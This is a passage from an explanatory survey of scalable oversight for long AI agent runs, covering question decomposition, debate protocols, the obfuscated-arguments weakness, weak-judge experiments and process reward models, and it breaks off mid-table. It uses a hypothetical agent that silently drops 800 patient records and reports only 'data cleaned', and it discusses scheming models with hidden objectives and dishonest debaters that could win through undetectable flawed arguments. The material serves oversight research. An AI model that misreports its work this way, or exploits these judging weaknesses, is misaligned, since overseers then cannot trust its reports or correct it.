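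An overseer who is looking for faults can often avoid repeating every question. If each question has a 1% false-alarm rate, a sound trajectory will set off about six false alarms. If a second person rechecks only those six, the overseer wrongly rejects about 6% of sound trajectories instead of 99.8%.

Rechecking alarms doesn't catch missed faults, because they raise no alarm. However, the chance of missing a particular fault doesn't grow with the size of the tree. If only one of the 625 questions would expose the hospital's error, the chance of missing it depends on how often people get that question wrong. That rate is probably much higher than 1%, since most of the other questions may be as easy as checking a multiplication. An expert's time is then best spent on the few difficult questions that could change the conclusion.

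Comparing answers with each other can also reveal errors with little effort. Christiano and colleagues used a program as the reviewer, and it returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. In a route-finding problem, for example, it checked that the first stop on a proposed route was directly connected to the starting point. A similar check at the hospital would compare the 10,000 records supplied with the 9,200 used to calculate the average. The mismatch would prompt someone to ask about the other 800, though it wouldn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

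During training, iterated amplification splits each question only once and has the current model answer the parts directly, instead of working through the full tree. Mistakes the model has already learned can therefore pass into the new answers. Debate saves effort by having two models argue over which branch of the tree a judge should examine.

### When the parts depend on each other

Much long work has to happen in order. Christiano and colleagues argue that it can still be split into separate questions, because one copy of the model can wait for another's answer. They add that the copies need to improve on a single copy only slightly, since a team of ten that does just 10% better than one still gives the model something to learn from.

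This deals with the order of the work, but not how much information has to pass between the parts. In the shuffling problem, whoever answers the second question needs only one position from the first. At the hospital, whoever judged session 2 would need to know which records the agent had dropped and what those patients had in common, but the agent wrote only "data cleaned" in its note.

Research on agents suggests that this matters in practice. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compares a single agent with one that delegates parts of a task to others. Delegation tended to help when the parts had few links between them, while a single agent often did better on tightly linked work. Adding agents or levels of delegation didn't reliably help. The paper measures how well agents perform tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing their work. It also warns that delegation can make failures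 harder to audit, because the agents may coordinate in ways difficult to follow.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a way to measure failures that don't show up when each part of a long task is tested separately. It divides the task into stages with clear tests and starts the agent at each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier work is correct. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time. If nothing went wrong between stages, it would complete the whole task about 66% of the time. If it actually completes 40%, the missing 26 points come from something the separate tests didn't capture, such as a poor handover. The hospital agent, for example, would probably pass session 2 if it started with a representative file. Researchers could test reviewers the same way, by comparing verdicts on separate parts with verdicts on the whole.

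Reviewers can also lose the context they need to understand a part. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model saw a short passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for "their hand", and it reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this was an invitation to dance. A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. Signs of growing resentment may each be too small to include in a chapter summary, even if the resentment is a major theme of the book.

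One remedy is to let whoever answers a question look back at the full record. This seems to help only if they know what to look for. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested model judges that could return to earlier screenshots and actions, and found that access alone wasn't enough, because the judges also had to find the relevant evidence and work out what it meant for the user's request. A judge could confirm that the requested output existed but overlook a single action that made the run unacceptable.

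The opposite remedy is to ask narrow questions but show the whole trajectory each time. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that models could recognise useful actions they had overlooked when doing the task themselves, provided they saw the whole trajectory and were asked whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. These trajectories had at most 30 actions. When a trajectory has hundreds of steps, showing all of it to every reviewer brings back much of the reading that decomposition was supposed to save, at least for human reviewers.

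### Combining correct answers wrongly

Even if every answer is correct, a reviewer can become overconfident by wrongly treating the checks as independent. Suppose a reviewer thinks a forecast has a 30% chance of a serious fault and orders five checks. A sound forecast passes each check 90% of the time, while a faulty one passes 30% of the time. If the checks are independent and all five pass, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.2%. But if all five start from the agent's saved file, so that they always pass or fail together, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a fault is still 12.5%.

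Bowkis and colleagues think this is a serious gap in existing proposals. In their example, a developer wants to estimate the chance that its next AI agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The developer has ten research papers that each suggest the agent is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such agents behave, the risk is much higher than simply combining their results would suggest. The papers may also share errors because copies of one model wrote them or because their human reviewers have the same biases.

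According to Bowkis and colleagues, most decomposition methods assume that the answers are straightforward to combine. This holds for a mathematical proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is valid, but much less so for evidence that only makes a conclusion more or less likely. Some of the smaller questions also still require difficult judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often people do so in AI safety research.

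Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks as a possible aid. These are diagrams that record how confidence in one claim should affect confidence in others. For the hospital, the diagram would show a reviewer that all five checks depend on the claim that the saved file is representative, so an error there could undermine all of them. But somebody has to think of that claim before it can go in the diagram. Using fewer pieces of evidence would make the links easier to follow, although the overseer would then have to trust whoever selected the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. These studies would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. A high score would show that the condensed version was faithful, but not that the original conclusions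 were right.

### When each expert knows only one field

Even a well-chosen set of questions may require more knowledge than any one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice questions in which each possible answer falls in a different specialist's field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can rule out heart disease.

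For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. To estimate a model's accuracy from the "no" answers alone, let K be the number of options and q the share of questions on which the model avoids the option ruled out. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out option one time in K − 1, because the specialist was chosen at random. This gives:

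accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

The overseer needs more of these weak labels than of correct answers to get an equally precise estimate. It needs 3.5 times as many for a model that is 80% accurate on questions with four options, and 71 times as many for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues saw this problem with a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Their estimate from "no" answers alone was almost useless, at about 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points.

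Combining both kinds of label worked better. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, estimates from 300 correct answers had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Adding "no" answers reduced this to 1.8, and the average estimate matched the accuracy measured with the full answer key. Yin and colleagues also used weak labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat several designed by hand, though this doesn't show how much better the search would have done with correct answers.

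In these experiments, the researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the known solutions rather than asking specialists, so the results show that the statistics work when the experts are right. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap.

The method also estimates how often a model is right across many questions, which could help with training or with comparing agents, but the hospital can't use that estimate to judge whether this forecast is sound. Yin and colleagues suggest finding the cause of a single failure by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether they can rule out their own component. This works well if the fault lies within one component. In the earlier insurance case, everyone could correctly rule out their own part, because the fault lay in a check that nobody repeated. The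 same could happen at the hospital if the programmer vouches for the cleaning code, the statistician for the average and the admissions office for its figure of 100 patients a day.

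## Having two models debate a trajectory

Answering all 625 final questions in the earlier tree would take about 21 hours for one trajectory. In a debate, two models argue over where the fault lies, and the judge answers only the final question they still disagree about. In the hospital example, the judge could look into the 800 missing patients without checking the multiplication.

### How a debate narrows the question

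*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing faults in what the other has said. Neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer.

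Two models can debate a claim about a trajectory, such as "the bed forecast is sound", with one defending it and the other attacking it. The defender supports the claim with five smaller claims, and the critic picks the weakest. The defender then supports that one with five more. After four rounds, the critic has chosen one path through a tree with 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 endpoints, and the judge checks only the claim at the end of that path. In each round, the judge also checks that the five smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one. The judge therefore makes five judgements, which take ten minutes in total at two minutes each.

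A random spot check would be just as quick, but would have only a 1 in 625 chance of finding a single wrong answer. Debate can do better because the critic chooses where to look. If the main claim is false and the split is valid, at least one of the five smaller claims must be false. A critic that knows which one is false in each round can lead the judge to a false claim small enough to check. If the main claim is true and the defender has supported it with true claims, the critic loses because every path ends in a true claim.

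Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say experiments are needed to test whether it holds in a particular setting.

The judge also shouldn't rule too early. In one of their examples, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska model replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements might have chosen wrongly. A model that changes its suggestion to Hawaii halfway through loses, because one line of argument can represent the whole tree of possible arguments only if each side has used its best arguments from the start.

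Debate can also shorten a dispute about a long calculation. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, and the same method applies to the hospital's records. Suppose the defender claims that the 10,000 patients spent 50,000 days in bed, when the true total is 62,000. The defender must give a total for each half of the records. The two totals must add up to 50,000, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks out a wrong one. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and after 14 rounds the models disagree about only one patient, whose stay the judge can look up.

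The same halving would reduce a dispute about a 1,000-step simulation to one step in about ten rounds. But Irving and colleagues note that their method works only when the simulation is deterministic, meaning each state fully determines the next. A saved calculation may meet this condition, but an agent's choice of what to do next usually doesn't.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

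Such a judge can settle some questions alone. If a model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. With a critic as well, the defender wins if:

there is an argument x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is an answer x₂ … such that the judge accepts

Each round adds another "there is" or "for every", so the judge can settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice can't tell which move is best but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

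The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, always finding the best possible statement even if that takes unlimited computing power, and that the judge always answers the last question correctly. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve it. It shows that good enough debaters can make up for a judge's limits, but not that training will produce such debaters.

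People may also get the last question wrong. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. A judge who is sure that dropping incomplete records is harmless might reject the critic's best point. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, identifying good judges, or taking a majority vote, though a vote wouldn't correct a bias most judges share.

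For an agent that acts in the world, the proposal is to hold one debate per action, since each action depends on the results of earlier ones. An average-length trajectory in *LongRCA Bench* would need 156 debates. To save human time, a reward model could judge most of them. The debates are used to train the agent, which can then act without them. An overseer who wants to check a deployed agent's forecast would have to hold a new debate about it.

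### The hospital forecast as a debate

Suppose the defender claims that the hospital needs 500 beds because 100 patients arrive each day and stay five days on average. The critic points out that the average leaves out 800 of the 10,000 stays. The defender replies that these patients probably stayed about as long as everyone else, so leaving them out makes no difference. The critic says they stayed much longer. The two now disagree only about how long the 800 patients stayed, and the judge can have a clerk phone the wards about a sample of them. If the stays average around 20 days, the critic wins. The judge doesn't have to read the code or know how to forecast beds.

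Someone who splits a judgement into questions has to think of the missing patients themselves. Debate has an advantage because training rewards the critic for finding them, but that won't help if both models overlook the same kinds of problem.

A critic can also attack a result in which every recorded step is correct. In the earlier insurance case, if the defender claims that the quote follows company policy, the critic can add up the losses and compare them with the limit. This works only if the original documents are available and the debate is about the quote itself, not whether each agent did its job.

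The debaters can't settle a factual dispute without evidence that the judge can trust. Irving and colleagues say there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The hospital trajectory doesn't contain the 800 discharge dates, so if the wards can't supply them either, the judge can't find out how long those patients stayed. The critic could still argue that the records don't show how many beds the hospital needs, and the defender would then have to find a way to work out the number. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model for admitting ignorance only if it can defend that position, because otherwise models could claim ignorance whenever a question was hard.

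Refuting one claim is enough only when the conclusion depends on it. A forecast supported by ten weak pieces of evidence may still hold if one is refuted. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the defender has overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

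### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest model gives a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one of the argument's many claims must be wrong, but neither model can tell which.

Suppose the forecast relies on 625 small adjustments, such as those for holidays, staffing and patients' ages. Each looks reasonable, and together they lower the forecast from 620 beds to 500. The critic has learned from thousands of past forecasts that 500 is too low, but it can't explain this in a way the judge can check. If only one adjustment is wrong and the critic has to guess which, it will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose the debate.

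The critic could say that one of the adjustments must be wrong without saying which one. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct forecast. If the judge accepts that objection, no long argument can win, and if the judge rejects it, a false argument can win if it is long enough. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes optimal play, and a critic with unlimited computing power could check every adjustment.

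This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent may produce a faulty result through hundreds of plausible choices, and another model may be unable to find the bad one, as the low scores on *LongRCA Bench* suggest. However, a critic can win without finding the root cause if it identifies a false claim that the result depends on and the judge can check. In the earlier calendar tests, a critic could have won by opening the saved event and showing that it had no participants.

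### Two later protocols

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, deals with the unrealistic amount of computing power the earlier theorem allowed the debaters. The judge follows a fixed set of rules, and the payoffs are:

defender's payoff = chance that the judge accepts the claim

critic's payoff = 1 − defender's payoff

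The paper constructs debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited and its opponent's is not. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can do their part with a realistic amount of work.

These protocols suit tasks that someone could complete by following a written procedure of manageable length, even if some steps require human judgement. Unlike the halving method for simulations, they also cover procedures that involve chance. For an agent trajectory, they could help settle whether a program ran correctly or whether 5 days is the right average for the saved file. But there is no complete written procedure for deciding whether a forecast is sound. If there were, it would include asking about the missing patients. When the models have to invent their own way of splitting a question, the obfuscated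 arguments problem can return.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tackles this problem by changing the critic's task. The defender, now called the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones as before. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says it is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check.

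Suppose again that one of 625 claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 624/625, or 99.84%. The prover can't reliably win by challenging these numbers, because it doesn't know which claims deserve a higher one. But if the conclusion needs all 625 claims, and we treat them as independent for simplicity, its probability is only:

0.9984⁶²⁵ ≈ 37%

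The estimator has now expressed serious doubt about the conclusion without having to locate the flaw.

However, if the estimator had given each claim 99.99%, the conclusion's probability would have been about 94%. Few judges could tell 99.84% from 99.99% on a single claim, yet that difference decides the outcome. The protocol's guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. A chain of 625 claims that must all be true is not stable. A forecast that adds up separate estimates from 25 wards is more stable, because a 1% error in each estimate changes the total by at most 1%.

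The paper proves that, under its stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. This is progress on arguments that meet these conditions, but linked decisions may often violate the stability assumptions, because each can depend on all the earlier ones being right. Asking the agent for independent evidence, such as last year's occupancy by ward, might make some of its results easier to debate.

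### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two search programs had access to the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. The programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time after a debate with six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

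These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between only two digits after a debate but among all ten without one. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit out of the ten, the judge's accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate still helped, but neither program could misreport a pixel, whereas a model debating a trajectory can misdescribe what happened in it.

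Later experiments used written questions, and their results were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace some of the variation to whether the judge could see the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. When the judge could also read the passage, debate had less of an advantage over consultancy, the usual comparison, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker judges on maths, coding, logic and other tasks and found smaller gains. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters bringing evidence to the judge rather than helping the judge reason.

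Someone reviewing a long trajectory has access to all the evidence but little time to read it. A debater could help by finding the right passage, even if it doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. This is an inference from experiments on short tasks, which did not test it.

Training the debaters may also help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when models had practised debating against themselves.

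### The 2026 test with weaker judges

Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. These tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict. In each of five model pairs, the stronger model proposed answers and acted as critic, and the weaker model judged them. On their own, the stronger models solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the tasks, and the judges solved between 12.5% and 65.2%.

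The main comparison was between debate and open consultancy. In both, the proposer wrote an answer and then argued for it over two rounds. In the debate, a critic also read the answer, decided whether to agree, and argued for its own view. Neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In shorter versions of both, the judge saw only the answer in consultancy, and only the answer and the critic's opening position in debate.

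The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1 because accuracy can make a lenient judge look good. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

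The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. It also shows, for the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, how often the judge worked through the problem on its own instead of relying on what the other models wrote.

| Task | Debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge's own checking, consultancy | Judge's own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
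| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the small changes in the other two could easily be chance. The 14-point gain on code depended partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

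In the three pairs that improved, the judge's approval rate for incorrect answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. In training, fewer faulty answers would therefore earn a reward. Arguments from the proposer alone made judges more likely to approve its answer whether it was right or wrong. The critic could point to something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

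Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that improved with debate and the two that didn't. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was without a critic. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good. The judges in those two pairs also did less checking of their own when a critic took part, and summarised its objection instead of testing it. The hospital's judge would make the same mistake if it noted that the two models disagreed about the 800 patients but didn't phone the wards.

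The hypothesis that these differences matter is promising, but it rests on only five pairs. The differences also occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and the researchers acknowledge that the pairs differ in general ability too. It would still be sensible to check both conditions on a sample of similar runs before relying on a critic, as Elasky and colleagues recommend.

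Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairs that improved, judges gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening message accounted for the whole gain. On the coding tasks, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, which suggests that debate doesn't help there simply by giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues haven't run that comparison on the logic puzzles.

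The results are therefore better evidence for independent critique than for the full debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. A single objection can settle whether a program is correct if it includes an input that breaks the program. A dispute about a long trajectory may take several rounds to reach something that easy to check, and these tasks provide little evidence about whether the extra rounds would work.

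Judges who still erred on the logic puzzles mostly did so by adopting the proposer's view of the problem, while those who erred on code mostly took shortcuts. A judge reading the hospital trajectory could make both mistakes by accepting the note "data cleaned" and checking only the calculation that followed.

Elasky and colleagues' debates on BigCodeBench, another coding test, also exposed places where the automatic tests didn't match the written instructions. A critic can therefore be useful even when a program does the scoring, provided someone investigates disagreements instead of assuming the program is right.

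### From short tasks to agent trajectories

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the ability gap between the overseer and the supervised model grows. They used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given gap. But success fell in all four games as the supervised model became stronger, so debate doesn't remove the need for capable overseers. The ranking is based on only these four games and may not hold for trajectories.

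It is unclear how any of this carries over to agents. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that existing oversight methods focus mainly on single exchanges, not sequences of actions. Elasky and colleagues cite long-term planning as one motivation for their work but leave multi-turn tasks for future research. A useful test would plant a fault early in a long trajectory, then compare judges who have a critic with judges who spend the same time reading alone. It should also include sound trajectories, to measure how often a persuasive critic makes the judge reject good work.

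Debate might not train an honest agent even if its verdicts are accurate. Elasky and colleagues tested the verdicts but didn't train a model on them. They cite a proposal by Buhl and colleagues (2025) to train honest systems through debate, but that proposal also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, whether training converges, and how fully the models explore. Exploration matters because a judge can't reward an honest argument that neither model makes, and a model might avoid certain arguments so that training never reinforces them.

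### The discussion between Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, debated the prospects for this kind of work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is an edited record of the 90-minute discussion. To find their main disagreements, the two men took turns stating a belief the other might reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

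Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to act as people intend. He expects that today's institutions, or anything close to them, won't be able to solve it. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution hopes to make a difference, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

Even if a debate protocol worked as proved, it might not settle their opening disagreement. Developers would still have to choose to use it, find judges good enough for the final questions, and notice when its assumptions failed. Yudkowsky doubted whether institutions could solve the problem at all, and so far researchers have run the experiments on tasks with known answers.

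Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that the right time to slow AI development is now, and that a careful analysis would probably show it has already passed. He thinks it would be hard for one developer to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

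## Scoring individual steps

A debate ends in a verdict on one claim, but training an agent requires more detailed feedback, because a single reward at the end of a run gives very little indication of which step was at fault. Identifying one faulty step among 150 takes about 7.2 bits of information (log₂ 150), while a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, even if it is perfectly accurate.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, put the problem into a formula. They trained models to write long reports paragraph by paragraph, and in their analysis the reward for a report is the sum of the rewards its paragraphs deserve. Training on that total adjusts each paragraph in proportion to:

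reward for this paragraph + rewards for all the other paragraphs

If a run has 150 steps whose quality varies independently and by the same amount, a step's own quality accounts for only 1/150 of the variation in the reward it receives. The noise from the other 149 steps averages out over many attempts, but slowly.

Rewarding each paragraph separately raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and did better than rewarding the report as a whole. The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, which favours methods that learn to produce what that model scores highly, but the methods kept their ranking when a Qwen model did the scoring. A bigger doubt is whether separate step rewards can be added up when decisions are linked. No fixed reward is right for the hospital agent's deletion, because the harm it does depends partly on the later sessions.

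### Where step scores come from

A process reward model takes the task and the steps so far and returns a score for the latest step, often the probability that it is correct. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of several attempts, to choose the next step while an agent is working, or to train the agent. To build the reward model, they first need examples of scored steps.

People can label the individual steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual procedure for maths and common-sense questions. Annotators compare a model's solution with a reference solution and look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that prevents the model from reaching the right answer unless it revises that step. They mark the steps before the error as correct and the later ones as incorrect.

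This rule suits a short solution better than an agent's run. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back, and the agents in *TRAJDEBUG* repaired most of their less serious errors. At the hospital, nobody has a reference solution, so an annotator might well approve the deletion. If the annotator caught it, the rule would then require them to mark the correct multiplication as incorrect. The labels are also expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) notes about PRM800K, an early collection in which human experts labelled each step of maths solutions.

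Repeated continuations avoid most of this labour. Developers stop a run at some point, let the agent finish it several times from there and count the successes. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed when they start just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed when they start just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step's score is:

0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success were 50% both before and after a step, a drop at least this large would still appear by luck about 4% of the time, or about six times in a run of 150 steps. Running eight continuations after every step of one such run would still take about 90,000 further steps. The developer also has to restore the agent's environment before each continuation, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible once an agent has emailed a customer.

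*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut that gives a step a value of 1 if any of its continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the value would be 1 both before and after the step, so the drop would disappear.

However it is calculated, a continuation score doesn't measure whether the step itself was correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that it measures whether later steps succeed, and that it depends on which model continues the trajectory. An agent that always compared its file with the original records would still get the hospital forecast right, which would make the deletion look harmless.

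Jia and colleagues also train on final answers, but they assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their model estimates the chance that an error has occurred by each point in a solution. Training combines these estimates into a verdict on the whole solution, giving higher estimates more weight. When training used only the highest estimate, the model learned to judge finished solutions but gave meaningless values at every earlier point. With the weighted combination, it located errors in maths solutions better than other models trained on final answers alone.

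Hindsight offers another source of scores. It starts from a finished run and measures how much more likely an action looks once the result is known:

hindsight ratio = probability of the action given the successful result / probability of the action beforehand

Suppose an agent looking for a cup had a 20% chance of opening a certain cupboard, and would have had a 60% chance if it had known how the successful run ended. The ratio is 3, so opening the cupboard gets three times the usual credit. An action that looks less likely in hindsight has a ratio below 1 and gets less credit than usual.

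### How the scores enter training

Earlier, every step in an attempt received the same weight, which was the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Step scores add a second part:

weight of a step = (reward of the attempt − average reward) + w × (score of the step − average step score)

The weight w sets how much the step scores count. Many methods also divide each bracketed term by its standard deviation to put both on the same scale.

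In the earlier example, a reviewer mistakenly approved three forecasts of 500 beds, so every step in those forecasts received +0.25. Suppose a process reward model gives the deletion 0.1 and the multiplication 0.9, the average step scores 0.7, and w is 1. The deletion's weight becomes 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, and the multiplication's becomes 0.25 + 0.2 = +0.45. Training then discourages the deletion even though the reviewer approved the report. But this works only if the process reward model gives a low score to the mistake the reviewer missed.

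Step scores also help when every attempt fails, as often happens early in training, because the first bracket is then zero for every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts by a small model at several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed, which left 85.6% of the groups without a success. Human annotators and a model judge still found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts, such as a correctly executed command or some progress on the task.

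### The maths experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. Feedback on final answers was enough to get the answers right and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped get the reasoning right too. The news site Synced reports that the best models cut the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8% to about 13%, and the rate of reasoning mistakes from 14.0% to 3.4% (He, 2022).

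The following year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a conclusion more favourable to process feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used reward models to choose among many candidate solutions to competition problems. The model trained on step labels chose correct answers more often than the one trained on final answers.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" used harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels. Of these differences, the harder problems are probably the most relevant to long trajectories. In a short school problem, a right answer is fairly good evidence of right reasoning, so step labels add little. A longer solution has more places to go wrong, so a label that locates the error is more useful.

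The two papers also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback in most other cases. The hospital has no such measure, so by their rule it should use process feedback.

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that process supervision would make models both more capable and better aligned, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside maths. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that, even within maths, process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than the standard sets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research still concentrates on formal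 reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct.

### Promise and progress

Few of an agent's actions are correct or incorrect in that sense. Xi and colleagues therefore score each action by its promise (the chance that the agent will eventually succeed after taking it) and its progress (the change in that chance since the previous step). In the earlier case, the step had a promise of 0.25 and a progress of −0.50.

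Promise alone can be misleading. A step that does nothing in a run that was already going well might have a promise of 0.75 and a progress of zero. A step that raises a struggling run's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.40 might have a lower promise, but it accomplishes much more. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, but it can't finish the task without that step.

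They train one model to predict both quantities. To avoid running continuations from every step, they sample 16 complete runs per task and work backwards. The last step's target is the actual result, and the targets for earlier steps use the model's estimates for later steps. On two agent tasks, running continuations took 1.9 and 2.8 times as much generated text and gave slightly worse results.

Xi and colleagues tested the scores on three simulated tasks: buying a product that matches a description (WebShop), moving objects around a grid (BabyAI) and crafting items from ingredients (TextCraft). The agent used beam search, repeatedly proposing several next actions and keeping the highest-scoring ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B with the widest search, which kept eight candidates and tried eight continuations of each. The figures are percentage success rates, except for BabyAI,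 which has its own reward scale.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert examples, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
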